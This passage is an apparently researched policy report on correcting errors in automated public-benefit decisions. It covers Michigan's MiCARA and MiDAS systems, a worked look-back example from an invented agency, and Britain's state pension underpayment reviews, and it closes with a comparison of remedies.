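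The published results do not show how well the tool works. Knezek said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public reports that this amount came from about 1,500 of the reads, or $100 a read, while Blake reports that it came from all 17,500, or less than $9 a read. Neither report gives the share of these potential errors that staff confirmed, and Blake reports that the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly.

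*Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter to the department from the civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan, points out that the payment error rate does not count people whom the state wrongly refuses. A state can therefore improve its rate by refusing doubtful applications, even if some of the applicants qualify. The group fears that people with complex cases or limited English would be most at risk. A caseworker under pressure to avoid overpayments may treat a flag as a reason to refuse, although this does not show that MiCARA itself favours refusals.

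Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that states often introduce such systems without adequate testing, and that reviewers must understand a tool's limits so that they don't defer to it too readily. Michigan's earlier unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Gilman also said that fraud is rare, which makes false alarms common. Knezek described the tool as a way to target cases "most likely for fraud", but the state's page *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* explains that most payment errors are unintentional. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of fraud than of a payment error.

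According to the ACLU of Michigan, federal rules require states to get approval before using machine-learning tools in SNAP. States must also explain how they will monitor a tool's accuracy and audit its individual actions when someone appeals. In July 2026 the group asked for the department's application for approval, along with any records of accuracy tests and false outputs.

Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems. Nevada paid about $1 million for one that ranks cases by risk. The supplier, SAS, reported that the system helped staff identify $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. The state maintains that the system has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays.

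Michigan could test MiCARA by running it on the random samples of benefit cases and refusals that its quality control staff already check, then comparing the tool's flags with the reviewers' findings. It would need to use each file as it stood before approval, because staff may since have corrected the errors that the tool found. The sample of refusals would show whether the tool also detects people whom the state wrongly turned away. Comparing refusals with and without a flag would show whether flagged applicants were more likely to be denied benefits they qualified for.

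## From one confirmed error to everyone it affected

When a case check confirms an error, the agency should correct that person's decision and then look for everyone else affected by the same fault. This search, often called a look-back exercise, is much easier than a search for unknown errors because the agency knows what to look for.

### A deadline compared with the wrong date

Suppose the invented agency pays a winter heating grant to people on low incomes whose claims arrive by 31 March. Omar's claim form arrived on 28 March, but a clerk didn't enter it until 3 April, and the software refused it as late. A reviewer finds the arrival stamp on the form and confirms that the refusal was wrong.

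The agency pays Omar without waiting to find out who else lost money. The reviewer then follows the decision trace to find the cause. Both stored dates are correct, but the rule compares the deadline with the date of entry instead of the date of arrival. Every claim goes through this rule, so the error is systematic. If the clerk had mistyped the arrival date, the error would probably be isolated, although the agency should check other forms the clerk entered before assuming so. The agency should repair the rule before searching for other affected claims, or the software will keep producing new ones.

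A claim triggers the fault if it arrived by 31 March, a clerk entered it after that date, and the software refused it as late. The agency writes a database query that lists every claim with these features. It tests the query on claims whose paper forms reviewers have already read, including 20 that the software wrongly refused and 20 that arrived in April. Suppose the query lists only 16 of the 20 wrong refusals because the agency had closed and archived the other four. The agency then has to search the archive too, because a person who accepted a wrong refusal two years ago has lost as much as one who is still appealing.

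The full search divides the 3,000 claims that the software refused as late:

| Claims refused as late | Number | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by 31 March, entered later | 600 | Decide again with the corrected software |
| Arrived after 31 March | 2,100 | Check a random sample of 300 paper forms |
| No arrival date stored | 300 | Check every paper form |

The agency can't simply pay all 600 people, because the old software stopped at the date and never checked whether their incomes were low enough.

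The sample of 300 tests whether the query missed anyone. If all 300 claims really were late, the agency can be 95 percent confident that it wrongly refused no more than about 20 of the 2,100. If reviewers instead find, for example, a form that reached a local office on 30 March but was stamped at headquarters three days later, that is a different fault and needs its own query. No query will find people who never claimed because a call handler told them they were too late.

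### Why a large caseload helps

Suppose a fault affects one decision in 2,000. Reviewers who read 6,000 random files have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, and the reading takes 3,000 hours whatever the size of the agency. At a town council with 100,000 decisions, the fault affects 50 people, so the reading works out to 60 hours per affected person. At the invented agency, with 10 million decisions, it affects 5,000 people, and the reading works out to 36 minutes each. Even if reviewers then had to spend half an hour on each of the 5,000 files, this would take less than two reviewer-years.

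The agency loses this advantage if it cannot identify the affected cases from data it still holds. If the arrival date is missing, reviewers have to go back to the paper forms, and if the agency has shredded the forms, those 300 cases may stay unresolved.

Errors made by a statistical model can also be hard to find because, if a fraud score depends on 40 features, no short list of conditions may describe the people it misjudged. The agency could score everyone again with a better model and review the cases that change, but it would miss any mistakes the two models share. A safer approach is to select every decision that relied on the score, whether or not it looks wrong. This produces a much longer list, but the agency can compile it without understanding the model's errors.

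### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually chose cases in this broader way, although its system, MiDAS, used fixed rules. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. It sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures conflicted. If the person did not reply within 10 or 14 days, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of two to four times that amount.

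Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and announced that 93 percent were wrong, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases and adds that the US Department of Labor took part. The 93 percent figure is widely repeated, but Michigan Advance mistakenly credits the review to the state's Auditor General.

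The cases were not a random sample. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the state describes the cases it reviewed in 2016 as ones the computer had decided by itself. The 93 percent therefore says little about findings in which staff took part. The final official results, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), separate the two:

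| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

Overall, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70 percent, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. If all the cases from the 2016 review are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining computer findings. These results exclude 4,955 cases that people had already settled through appeals. The federal court later put the number of people involved at 67,740, but that figure probably counts cases, because it almost exactly matches the total of reviewed and appealed cases. The agency put the number of people at 49,910.

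Most people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reports that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers overturned every finding based on an unanswered questionnaire. They also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in one large group of cases with staff involvement. Giving people the benefit of the doubt was a fair way to treat accusations of fraud, but it means the reversal rates show how often the state lacked proof rather than how often people had claimed correctly.

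### How Michigan chose the cases

At first the agency rechecked only appealed cases, according to Representative Sander Levin in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. Metro Times reports that the agency took roughly 8,500 such cases back from the administrative court and, after reviewing most of them, had confirmed only 8 percent as fraud. The governor's office argued that state law barred reopening cases more than a year old. Levin said the US Department of Labor had told his office that this limit did not apply to cases the state had handled in violation of federal rules, according to Michigan Public (2016).

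In January 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency extended its review to cases with staff involvement, announcing the change in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Without that step, roughly 9,900 of the findings it later reversed would have stood.

The results of a search for only "automated" decisions would also have depended on the definition of that word. The agency told the court that about 14.8 percent of its findings potentially came from automated adjudication under the plaintiffs' definition, but in its own final results it attributed 64 percent to the computer. MiDAS logged the word "batch" beside each step it carried out automatically. But an employee's name beside a step did not prove that the employee had used judgement, because staff could apply the same decision trees as the software.

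The averaging was easier to detect because it produced identical weekly wages. The agency recorded Khadija Cole as earning exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. A query for identical weekly wages would find many cases like hers, but it would also return people on fixed salaries whose figures were right, so reviewers would still need the payroll records.

Each fault needs its own query because different faults harmed different people. Some never received the questionnaire, some received it but could not tell what they had done wrong, and others lost because of averaging. Partly for this reason, the federal court refused in December 2020 to let five people sue on behalf of everyone. But it saw a possible basis for a group claim by people whom the agency had found guilty solely for not returning the questionnaire.

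Correcting a decision also did not guarantee that the person heard about it. In October 2016 the agency mailed a new decision to Kristen Mendyk, but the letter came back as undeliverable, as earlier letters to her had. In April 2017 she signed an agreement admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70.

In a separate state case, people sought damages for the harm the findings had caused. Only those from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could join, according to State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). About 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Someone whose wages the state began seizing a year before the cutoff could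 get a refund through the review but no share of the settlement.

### Underpaid state pensions in Britain

DWP also had to look back over many years, but its staff had made most of the errors. Under the old state pension rules, many married women, widows and people over 80 qualified for increases that depended on a spouse's record or on their age. According to Computer Weekly, the payment system dated from 1988 and required manual interventions that caseworkers sometimes failed to make. The earliest underpayment found by 2021 went back to 1985, and the largest was £128,448.37, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayments of State Pension* (2021).

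In January 2021 DWP began using its computer records to identify pensioners in these groups, and staff then reviewed the cases individually. The final count, to 31 March 2025, is in DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025):

| Group | Cases reviewed | Underpayments found | Share | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 321,439 | 47,004 | 15 percent | £252.8 million |
| Widowed | 465,316 | 50,261 | 11 percent | £483.4 million |
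| Over 80 | 90,753 | 33,683 | 37 percent | £68.5 million |
| Total | 877,508 | 130,948 | 15 percent | £804.7 million |

Some people appear in more than one group, so the totals count cases, not individuals. Staff reviewed about seven cases for each underpayment they found. That is a very good hit rate for a search of this kind, because DWP knew which groups to check.

The exercise took more than four years. DWP had planned to finish by the end of 2023, according to Which?'s *Underpaid state pensioners receive £571m in repayments*. DWP's published results cover the arrears but not staff costs. The exercise also affected other pensioners, because DWP moved employees to it from new pension claims. The number of unfinished claims rose from the usual 40,000 or so to 80,000 in July 2021, according to Financial Reporter's *134,000 people underpaid £1bn in state pensions, NAO investigation reveals*.

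The estimates were also unstable. DWP at one point expected to find 237,000 underpaid pensioners, owed £1.46 billion, according to Which?'s *State pension underpayments hit £670m*. Interim results, by contrast, could suggest too few underpayments. By February 2024 staff had found underpayments in 7 percent of the widowed cases they had reviewed, but the figures imply a rate of about 17 percent in the cases they reviewed later. Applying the early rate to the whole group would have underestimated the total by about 17,000 underpayments.

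The National Audit Office warned that DWP was likely to have made mistakes when it answered pensioners' enquiries about underpayments in the first half of 2021, according to Holyrood's *DWP underpays 134,000 pensioners, report finds*. The auditors also criticised DWP for not assessing whether the individual errors it had detected pointed to a wider fault. Without that assessment, an agency can spend years correcting the same mistake case by case and never look for the other people it affected.

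### A second fault, and letters instead of reviews

After the first set of errors, DWP checked a sample of pensions in full and found a different fault. Since 1978, parents who received child benefit should have got Home Responsibilities Protection, which reduced the number of years of National Insurance they needed for a full basic pension, but many mothers' records lacked it. Before 2000, child benefit forms did not require a National Insurance number, so the government had often failed to link a mother's claim to her pension record (LCP, *Government 'as good as gives up' on mothers missing millions*).

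The missing number also made the affected people harder to identify. HMRC wrote to about 370,000 people who might have lost out, asking them to use an online checker and then make a claim. By the time of DWP's 2024–25 accounts, this had led to corrections for only 12,379 pensioners, who received £104 million, an average of about £8,400 each.

DWP originally estimated that 90 percent of eligible people would get their records corrected, but later cut that to 8 percent, according to LCP, a pensions consultancy. The amount it set aside for future payments fell from £1.2 billion to £29.8 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2024-25*. The reduction mainly reflects the number of people expected to apply, not a lower government estimate of how many mothers lost money.

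LCP also reports that some people thought the letters might be a scam. Its partner Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, blames the complicated online process and wants a new campaign with an easier way to apply. According to an October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026), HMRC has since made its letters clearer and is still contacting people, but those it contacts must make a claim themselves. The National Audit Office reports that DWP estimates it underpaid state pensions by £390 million in 2025–26, so the completed exercise did not end the underpayments.

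### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it works | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction | Stored data is enough to decide the case | People with missing or wrong data, or whose bank details have changed |
| Individual review | Staff can find the missing facts | People outside the groups reviewed, and those who die while waiting |
| Invitation to apply | Only the person can supply the facts | People who do not receive, trust or understand the letter |

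An agency can combine all three methods. It could correct Omar's group automatically, have staff check the forms without an arrival date, and write only to people whose forms have disappeared. HMRC could not credit everyone it wrote to, because some had lost nothing. But it could fill in the parts of the claim it already knows, phone people who do not reply, and take their remaining answers during the call.

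A query for official errors will also miss people who lost money because the law required them to make a claim and they didn't. Before 2008, a married woman whose husband reached pension age after her had to make a new claim to get the increase based on his record. DWP's estimates of the state pension errors excluded women who never claimed, because officials had made no mistake in their cases. Some of them lost as much as women whose claims DWP mishandled.

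If an underpaid person has died, an agency can pay the arrears to the estate if it can find one. DWP usually deletes a pensioner's records four years after the pensioner's death or, if the pensioner was married, four years after both spouses have died. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* reports that DWP therefore does not know how many underpaid pensioners have died. In August 2021, DWP still had no approved plan for tracing estates. Its final count includes underpayments for which it has found no estate, but does not show how many there are. Dividing its total arrears by its average payments suggests that DWP had not paid arrears for about 13,000 of the 130,948 underpayments, including roughly 9,000 in the widowed group. Many of these may be cases in which it found no estate.

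An invitation sent to a dead person's last address is unlikely to reach the heirs, and they may not know that anyone owed the person money. The agency could instead look for relatives through death registrations and probate records. It should keep its list of unpaid amounts open indefinitely, so that an heir who comes forward years later can still collect.

### Paying first and checking afterwards

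The agency should restore payments before checking each case if most of the decisions are probably wrong and people depend on the money. Suppose a fault stopped benefits of £600 a month for 100 people, 80 of whom still qualify, and the reviews will take three months. If the agency restores everyone's benefit immediately, it will pay £36,000 to the 20 people who do not qualify, though it may recover some of it. If it waits, the other 80 will go without £144,000 in total while they try to pay for rent and food. The same reasoning supports restoring child benefit that an agency stopped because of unreliable travel data.

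Suspending the collection of a disputed debt is easier to justify, because the agency can resume it if the debt proves genuine. Michigan agreed to this only in January 2017, when a judge approved a halt to collection until staff had reviewed and confirmed each finding, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state had stopped making automated findings in August 2015, but it kept collecting debts the system had already created, and took money from Mendyk's wages until July 2016.

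Large arrears usually need a check before payment. A pensioner may have received too much of another benefit because her pension was too low, and DWP's reviews sometimes found that this overpayment cancelled out all the arrears. But a long check is risky for someone who is 90. DWP gave priority to widowed people and those over 80. An agency can also immediately pay the part of the arrears it is sure about and settle the rest after the review.
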